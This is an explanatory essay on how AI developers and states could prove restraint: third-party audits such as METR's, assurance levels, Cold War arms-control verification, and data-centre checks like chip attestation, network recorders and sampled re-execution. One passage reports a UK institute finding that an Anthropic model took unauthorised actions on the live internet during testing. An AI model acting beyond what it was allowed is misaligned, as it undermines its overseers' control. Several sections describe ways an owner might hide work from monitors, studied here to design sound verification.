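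Redaction weakens an audit most when the evidence is commercially valuable. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). As a result, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

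That is still progress if METR would have spoken up about a problem. It sometimes does, which makes its approval mean more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Levels of assurance

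Both a brief visit and a permanent presence can be called an audit, so skeptics need a way to tell them apart. Miles Brundage, whose 2024 essay on credible signalling was mentioned earlier, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work on this. The think tank wants outside audits of the leading AI developers to become effective and universal. It accepts free use of those developers' models but not their money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The donors who gave it $7.5 million include employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports.

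*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and co-authors at dozens of organisations, proposes that auditors use deep but secure access to private information to verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against standards. Audits should cover a company's public products, the models it uses only internally, its defences against theft, and how it makes decisions about safety. The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is a time-limited system audit, while AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

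The levels are useful because they would stop a company from advertising a week's visit and a year's scrutiny in the same words. A business customer who mainly fears carelessness might be satisfied with AAL-1, but only something like AAL-4 would answer the doubts of skeptics who assume bad faith, such as a rival state. METR's work at OpenAI fell far short of AAL-4 because OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data.

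Nothing yet requires companies to buy audits at any level. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that California dropped an audit requirement from its proposals before SB 53 passed. Brundage hopes that insurers and large customers will demand audits. In autumn 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but someone still has to check that they keep this pledge.

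Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody has a settled method for testing such claims. She would rather companies published more of the evidence. Her objection has less force against audits of promised restraint, because these audits examine what has already happened. For example, auditors can use logs to check whether an analyst asked a model to track an American, once the two sides have agreed on what counts as tracking.

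Nobody has published an audit of that kind for military use. An auditor at Anthropic would learn little about the Pentagon's use of Claude, because Anthropic cannot see it. At OpenAI, an auditor with a security clearance could read the contract, sample requests at random and check whether the filters and staff had caught the breaches. The Pentagon would have to agree, and could classify the results. Its inspector general could do the same work without the company, but is part of the government that citizens distrust.

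### Systems outside the audit

A clean audit covers only what the auditor examined. Suppose a company runs ten AI systems and an audit covers six. If the company chooses the six, it can keep a forbidden project among the other four and pass every time. A restrained company will also pass, so a clean result is not evidence of restraint. If the auditor chooses the six at random, the audit will miss a single forbidden project 40% of the time. A skeptic who thought there was a 40% chance that the company was restrained should raise that to about 63% after a clean result. Both audits cover six systems, so a skeptic should find out who chose the systems before considering how many were covered.

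Random selection needs a complete list, and the company usually writes that list. Auditors can check the list against records the company keeps for other reasons, such as payroll, electricity bills and customer invoices, much as METR checked its transcripts against the message board. A company that was breaking its limits would then have to falsify several sets of records consistently. This makes lying harder within one organisation, but it cannot rule out the use of another company's model or of a data centre that appears in no one's records.

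### Auditors a rival would trust

A rival state may care more about an auditor's nationality than its methods. China has no obvious reason to believe METR, a Californian non-profit, if it reports that an American company or the Pentagon is behaving well. Even if China thought METR was honest, it would know that American law could stop METR from publishing its findings.

Suppose a rival puts the chance that an actor is restrained at 5%, and thinks an auditor from the actor's own country would report 20% of violations. A clean report from that auditor raises the rival's estimate to about 6%. If the rival thinks its own inspectors would report 90% of violations, a clean report from them raises the estimate from 5% to about 34%, even if they do exactly the same work as the auditor.

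There is a modest precedent for testing by foreign governments. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic acknowledged the finding in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But Britain is one of America's closest allies, and the institute was testing the model and could not see how the US government uses it.

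A joint team, with some auditors appointed by each side, would go further. Both groups would have to sign the report. The rival would have inspectors it believes, and the host's auditors could protect it from invented accusations by publishing a dissent. If the two groups disagreed, everyone else would at least know what the dispute was about. The two sides could also use auditors from a country they both trust, though few such countries have people who can audit a frontier AI company.

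Foreign audits are hard to arrange because the auditors would learn sensitive information. Anthropic would not let METR publish evidence that might help other American companies, and the Pentagon would be far less willing to show its request logs to Chinese inspectors. The logs would prove restraint, but they would also reveal which targets interest American analysts. The two sides could limit what inspectors learn by agreeing on narrow yes-or-no questions. They could also run the tests inside sealed hardware that releases only the result, but the rival would then have to trust the hardware.

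## How did arms-control rivals check each other, and what carries over to AI?

For decades, American and Soviet negotiators also looked for ways to prove restraint without revealing secrets about their bomb tests, missiles and germ laboratories. They succeeded for some weapons and gave up on others.

### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive for both sides, so rivals ought to agree to stop them more often than they do. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but an incomplete one according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect anything. States refuse because inspectors looking for one weapon also see the rest of the base, and may learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

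In their model, one state may arm in secret while its rival watches, and the deal ends if the rival finds out. Leaving out the model's discount on later gains, the first state keeps its word when:

chance of being found out × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of arming

Suppose the deal is worth 10, the new weapons would bring a gain of 60, and a year of secret work costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success. The right-hand side is 5, so the chance of being found out has to be at least 50%. A state that succeeds is always found out, because it would show off its new weapons to get a better bargain. The rival therefore has to catch at least 44% of the attempts that fail. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the rival has to catch at least 76% of them, so it has to watch a state more closely if that state could arm faster.

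If spies and satellites catch enough cheating, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise one state has to let inspectors in, which it can safely do only up to a point. Past that point, its rival would learn enough to gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If inspectors have to go further than that to catch enough cheating, no deal is possible, although both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

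Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would find some stocks of war material at a "dangerously low level". France might then have doubted that Britain could help defend it against Germany.

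Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam's rule, he could have let them go as far as the Americans wanted. That may be too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which was another reason to keep inspectors out.

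### Bargaining over inspections, 1958–63

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces what followed the Geneva meeting through declassified documents.

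Most of the trouble was over underground tests, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the Americans thought only a site visit could settle which it was. In late 1958 the US Air Force concluded from new test data that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so inspectors would need many more visits. But it had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union, and Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

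Washington wanted inspectors to visit one in five of the unexplained tremors, or 20 a year if there were 100. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet counter-offer of three to August 1960. Moscow withdrew it in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept an American offer of two to four inspections. The chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, denied having made one. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, said he had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that the number would have to be nearer eight to ten. He had also explained that two or three would be too few because the United States could never risk using its last visit of the year, and so would hesitate to use any of them.

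By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. A simple calculation shows how much these numbers mattered. Suppose that a government hides five tests a year among its unexplained tremors, and that inspectors choose which tremors to visit at random. Their chance of visiting at least one of the tests is:

| Inspections a year | If there are 100 tremors | If there are 50 tremors |
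|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 28% |
| 7 | 31% | 55% |
| 20 | 68% | 93% |

In practice inspectors would have done better, because intelligence reports would have pointed them to suspicious places. If the Air Force's estimate was twice the true number, correcting it would have helped about as much as raising the quota from three to seven. But no one could calculate what chance was high enough. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, while conservative senators wanted an airtight one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, describes both quotas, three and seven, as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

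Khrushchev had much the same worry as the British admirals. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The danger was real, since Eisenhower had valued the idea of placing "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union.

The uninspected pause in testing lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and did so in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organisation, lists doubts about verification among the problems in the talks, along with domestic pressure to test again. When the last round of negotiations opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Within weeks the three governments had signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space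 and underwater. Each could check compliance with national technical means, its own ways of watching the others, such as aircraft that sample the air for fallout.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which then became routine. It helped public health a great deal but did little to slow the arms race. Governments that want to limit AI could make the same kind of bargain, banning only what they can already detect.

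### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Much of the evidence was seismic, and it was ambiguous. Seismic waves stay stronger in the cold, hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in the hotter rock under Nevada. A Soviet bomb therefore produced a stronger signal than an American bomb of the same size, and analysts disagreed about how much to correct for this.

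The two sides also wanted to use different instruments. The Americans preferred to bury a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which can be far away. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side let the other side try out its methods on a real explosion at the host's test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September.

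The experiment let each government see how well the instruments worked on a bomb that both were measuring, and it made a strong seismic signal easier to interpret. It did not check whether anyone was obeying the treaty. A 1990 protocol allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. Because a cable near a bomb can pick up electrical signals that reveal its design, the protocol let the side conducting the test fit devices to block them.

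Joint testing of checking equipment may be the easiest Cold War practice to copy for AI, because rivals can do it before they agree on any limit. Daley recommends that AI laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start with national or unofficial trials. As a precedent, he cites a group of scientists who worked for two decades on methods that became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

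### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It allowed the SS-25, a longer-range Soviet missile whose first stage looked almost the same. Both travelled on trucks inside sealed canisters, so the Soviets could have hidden a banned SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Satellites could count silos, but they could not see inside a canister or reliably follow a truck at night.

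American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". They decided they could not accept their own proposal when they realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed to a narrower arrangement in which each could station inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, the Americans X-rayed a small section of the canisters that came out. This showed which missile was inside without revealing how the permitted one worked.

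Inspectors also needed a way to check missiles already at SS-25 bases. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening a missile by measuring the pattern of neutrons that escaped through the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this as an example of verification based on a physical measurement that experts on both sides can check.

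US officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, and accepted this. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, during a dispute over scanning procedures. Still, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles between them.

Technology was only part of the reason the talks succeeded. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little harm to Soviet power. So the trade-off depends partly on who judges the danger. This makes the theory harder to test, because any failed negotiation can be explained by saying that somebody thought the risk was too high. The Soviet case is also mildly encouraging for AI, where the people best placed to judge the danger of an inspection may also have the most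 to hide, because it suggests that leaders can overrule them.

### Learning "yes" or "no" and nothing else

Warheads are harder to check than missiles, because the radiation that proves a warhead is real also reveals how it is built. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation and passes the data to a computer inside a sealed box. The computer checks a few agreed points, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. It then switches on a green or red light and discards the data.

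The barrier shifts distrust from the warhead to the box. The host worries that a box built by the inspectors would secretly record the measurements, and the inspectors worry that a box built by the host would always show a green light. One remedy is for the host to build many identical boxes. The inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart at home, and the box that has measured a warhead never leaves the country. Even with a trusted box, checking only a few agreed points can be too weak a test, since a plain lump of plutonium might pass.

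In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that compares a warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine, such as one the inspector picked at random from a missile on duty. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Neutrons pass through each warhead onto a set of detectors, which would normally produce an image of the inside. But the host country has secretly loaded each detector in advance with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to about the same total. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot and 500 at another. The host loads 700 and 500, so both detectors finish at about 1,000 and the image is blank. A fake that lets 600 through at the first spot would push that detector to 1,300.

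A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the fake, so the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes with which warhead. Half the time, the rigged set is used on the genuine warhead and exposes the cheating. Over ten rounds, a cheating host would escape detection only about once in a thousand attempts. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method works on blocks of steel and aluminium, but no treaty has used it on warheads.

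A rival could ask similarly narrow questions about a data centre, such as whether it ran any training job above an agreed size. Daley points out that repeated questioning is a more serious problem here than with warheads. A single answer may reveal almost nothing, but a long series of dated answers could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and when its equipment fails. A rival could store the answers and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants negotiators to measure what a checking system reveals under repeated questioning, and to let the inspected side see what inspectors have collected.

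### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then built up a huge secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

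From 1995 negotiators tried to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention under which countries would declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets and its own work on defences against germ weapons. Both arguments had some merit, although the second could also be used to shield work that other countries would find alarming. That September the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see how easily terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless substitutes, but a foreign inspector would have had trouble telling what it was for.

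*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military ones. In Daley's summary, a missile silo is easy to recognise and has no other purpose, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Daley adds that the protocol also failed for ordinary political reasons, such as disputes over export controls, so the biology made agreement harder but not impossible.

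The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how far inspectors can go in a similar industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private chemical plants as well as military sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, though none ever has. Under what the treaty calls managed access, the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It can also restrict chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present, which acts as an information barrier. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in other ways.

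Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Chemical weapons are still easier to monitor than biological ones because an army needs tonnes of chemicals, while someone with a small sample of bacteria can grow more.

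### Are AI chips like missiles?

Chips are the part of AI most like a Cold War weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, note that they are traceable and countable and that few companies can make them. Nuclear inspectors require a plant to list all its nuclear material, then check whether the opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments equals what they find. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes similar lists of data-centre hardware, though she thinks they are unlikely soon because no authority could demand them. Chips would be easier to account for than uranium in one way, because they can be counted exactly, while measurements of uranium gas or powder always contain some error.

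However, a rival would learn less from an accurate count of chips than it did from a count of missiles. Developers keep finding better ways to train and run models, so the same number of chips can do more each year, while the damage a warhead can do stays about the same. Daley warns that a laboratory could stay below an agreed limit on computing and still build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent.

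The biggest difference is that AI use leaves inspectors less evidence to find afterwards than nuclear work does. Inspectors can tell from uranium's enrichment level whether it suits a power station or a bomb, and swabs from a plant's walls can pick up tiny particles of it years later. Computations leave no such traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. Electricity bills and heat show that a data centre was busy, but not whether its chips were translating documents or choosing targets. Evidence of what the chips were doing has to come from records made while they were running, and a rival would need a reason to believe those records.

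AI also has the overlap between civilian and military uses that defeated negotiators on aircraft and germs. The same chips may train a commercial chatbot in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon. Daley places AI between missile silos and fermenters, because large data centres are as visible as silos, but it is as hard to tell what they are being used for as it is with a fermenter. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones. The chemical treaty is a better model for this than the missile treaties because its inspectors already work in private plants.

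Inspectors can't confirm that a trained AI model is gone by watching its deletion, as they could with missiles. INF inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up missiles, but a government could delete a model in front of foreign inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in another building. Biological weapons are the closest parallel, since a laboratory can destroy tonnes of anthrax and keep a vial. A check on a model's training therefore has to work before the training ends. After that, in Daley's words, a verification regime "provides information, not a warning".

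The faster a state could break out of a deal, the more closely its rival has to watch. Battleships took years to build, which gave rivals time to notice a violation. The IAEA can estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and schedule its visits accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that nobody can make such estimates for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Their argument concerns limits on building AI. Breaking a promise about its use, such as not searching citizens' messages, may take no longer than typing a request. Occasional inspections would do little to enforce such a promise unless the AI's use was also recorded between visits.

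Nuclear accounting methods suit limits on how many chips a state has and where it keeps them, but limits on how it uses them would need something more like an information barrier that runs continuously.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was the best-developed example of rivals inspecting each other's nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and expired on February 5, 2026. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two governments regularly exchanged data about their forces. On some visits, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count the shapes without seeing the weapons.

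The inspections failed for political reasons, since the method still worked. According to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, they stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says, less precisely, that Putin halted them in 2023. An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Inspections like those carried out before 2020 could have helped settle whether it did.

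In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied before the treaty expired. Without inspections, the promise would have had little credibility beyond what satellites could confirm.

People who propose inspections for AI often cite this history. It shows that bitter rivals can design checks that both accept, but also that either side can stop even good checks when relations break down. An AI agreement would have the same weakness. Its designers could at least make any stoppage obvious at once, so that it serves as a warning. They should also expect to lose expertise, because inspectors who have not inspected anything since 2020 retire or move to other work.

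The United States and China, the main rivals in AI, have never had such a treaty with each other. Their last formal meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China admits inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the two countries have never counted each other's warheads.

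On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Beijing may be more willing to talk, or it may only have wanted to avoid an argument at a summit it was hosting. Poor relations do not rule out a treaty, since the 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but that treaty needed no inspectors.

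## How could a data centre prove what its chips were used for?

Computing leaves no physical trace that inspectors can sample afterwards, so anyone who wants evidence of what a data centre did has to collect it while the chips are running. The owner may want to convince a skeptic that its chips ran the programs it declared, that they ran nothing else, and that the declared work was allowed. Engineers have proposed security features inside chips, recorders on network cables, trusted machines that repeat some of the work, and mathematical proofs. Each method still requires the skeptic to trust something, such as a manufacturer, a jointly run building or somebody's reading of the code.

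### Signed reports from the chip

Many data-centre processors can already produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software they are running. It usually describes the software inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner.

Suppose a hospital wants to run patient records through a model in someone else's data centre, but only if the software there stores nothing. The chip's manufacturer has put a secret key inside the chip and published a certificate that lets anyone verify signatures made with that key. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short string that identifies a file, because the same file always gives the same string and changing one letter gives a completely different one.

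The hospital's computer then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes. Without the random number, the owner could replay an old answer from when the machine was running the published code. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the code the owner has published. If both checks pass, it encrypts the records so that only the software in the sealed area can read them.

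The hospital no longer has to take the owner's word for which software is running, but it must trust the manufacturer and the seal, and somebody has to read the published code to confirm that it stores nothing.

### Apple's promise not to look

Apple built a service around this idea in 2024. Private Cloud Compute handles requests from iPhones and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple promises that it deletes a user's data after answering the request, and that even its own staff cannot read the data before then. Other cloud companies make similar promises, but in *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple points out that researchers generally cannot check them, and that an update could start recording users' data without any researcher being able to tell.

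Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and lack the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server. Apple adds the hash of each software release to a public log, and it cannot remove an entry without outsiders noticing. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in that log. Apple also publishes the software, supplies tools for running it on a Mac, and pays people who find flaws. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* puts the rewards at $50,000 to $1 million.

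These measures make it harder for Apple to lie. An ordinary cloud company could break a promise about logging by changing a few settings. Apple would have to enter its dishonest software in a public log and hope that nobody claimed a reward for exposing it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it, so a dishonest version could run for almost that long before a researcher could examine it, although Apple could not later deny having logged it.

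Users who suspect that Apple would build a dishonest server get less assurance from the arrangement, because Apple designs the chip, certifies the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. To guard against tampering, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an unaffiliated observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. Another company's relay hides the user's internet address, and the system that routes requests does not learn who sent them, so someone who corrupted a few servers could not steer a chosen person's requests to them. They would have to corrupt a large part of the system, which outsiders are more likely to detect.

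In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA's AI chips. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation there depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest manufacturer could not forge it alone. According to InfoQ (2026), the certificate company DigiCert also provides attestation that does not depend on Google's checks. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer trial, so some of the promised protections may not have been in place for early users.

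Apple's Private Cloud Compute is probably the best working example of a company letting outsiders check a limit it set on itself. The limit, "delete the data and let nobody read it", describes what a program does, so researchers can look for a breach in the program. But Apple's attestations cover only the servers that answer users' requests, and a rival state would want to know what every chip in the building was doing.

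### Recording what goes in and out

A verifier who does not trust the owner's chips can record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to do this. It would sit on every cable linking the AI chips to the outside world, compute a hash of each message, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The owner would keep the messages. If the verifier later asked about a particular hash, the owner would have to submit the message that produced it to a secure facility. If the owner had edited the message, its hash would no longer match.

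Either side might misuse the device. The owner might smuggle information out in ways that the hashes don't capture, for instance in spare fields of the network's data packets or in the timing of messages. The device therefore overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and it evens out the timing. The verifier might use the device to read the owner's messages. To prevent this, an optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything that travels to the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

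The recorder is meant to keep the results of a secret job from leaving the building, but it does not stop anyone from running the job. It should therefore work better against secret training, which produces a very large file, than against surveillance, which may produce only a list of forty names. The design also assumes that someone is physically watching the site, since an employee could otherwise carry a drive out. Cankaya and colleagues leave open how to stop people from hiding information in incoming requests that look ordinary.

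Power meters and activity counters could provide a cross-check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner trying to disguise the work. Still, a cheating owner would have to keep the power readings, the recorded traffic and the chips' attestations consistent with one another.

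### Repeating a random sample of the work

Hashes show that the owner has not changed its records since it hashed them. To find out whether the records were true to begin with, a verifier has to rerun the declared program on the declared input and see whether the output matches the record. Rerunning everything would take a second data centre as large as the first, so the verifier reruns a random sample. The owner must hand over all its hashes before it learns which records the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could falsify the rest.

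If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total, so 300 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million.

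| False records | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Inspectors can check a ban on large training runs with a modest sample of a data centre's records, because breaking the ban takes up a large share of the centre's time. Surveillance may take up only a small share. If Pentagon staff sent a model a million requests a week and falsified the records of 100 forbidden ones, only one record in 10,000 would be false, and inspectors would need a much larger sample to have a good chance of finding one.

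Verifiers should also sample jobs by chip time rather than giving every job an equal chance of being checked. Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 jobs, and one false entry conceals a job that used 30% of the centre's chip time. Checking 300 jobs at random gives a 30% chance of including the false entry. If the verifier instead picks 300 random hours of chip time and checks the jobs that used them, it is almost certain to include that entry.

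Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a version of this for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt or run a model. While the model runs at normal speed on ordinary chips, the provider saves intermediate results at regular points and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks blocks of the work, and a trusted execution environment in the provider's data centre repeats only those. The trusted environment never has to hold the whole model, which is often too big for it, and the customer never sees the model's weights.

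Jin and colleagues assume that nobody breaks the seal. They also have to accept small differences in the last digits of a repeated calculation, because AI chips do not always round numbers in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues warn that a dishonest owner can exploit this variation, so a verifier would want the tolerance to be as narrow as the chips allow.

### A data centre that both sides control

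A cloud customer may accept having the work rerun in a sealed area of the provider's own machine. Two rival states probably would not, and neither would send its secrets to the other's computers. Harack and colleagues propose a separate data centre that both states build, maintain and guard, so that neither can access the data inside.

The host's ordinary data centres would first produce hashes of their work, using either chips that can attest or recorders on the network. The host would then send encrypted samples to the joint site, where machines would check them against the earlier hashes, run the verifier's tests on them, and release only the results. The joint site would work like the information barriers that Russian and American scientists developed for warheads, except that it could run almost any test the two sides agreed on.

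That flexibility creates a problem the warhead barrier did not have. A host that knows every test in advance can prepare its samples to pass, but a verifier could use secret tests to extract confidential information from the samples. Harack and colleagues would let states keep at least part of their tests secret, and they call for research on ways to show that a secret test does what its author claims and nothing else.

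Harack and colleagues see advantages in using both attesting chips and network recorders, because the two depend on different manufacturers and an owner would have to defeat both to cheat. Some leading AI chips already have the necessary security features. Adding new features would take several years, because enough new chips would have to reach data centres. Rivals would also have trouble trusting those chips, since nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Network recorders need less advanced components, which the two sides could manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could produce the recorders in as little as several months, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about using them at scale.

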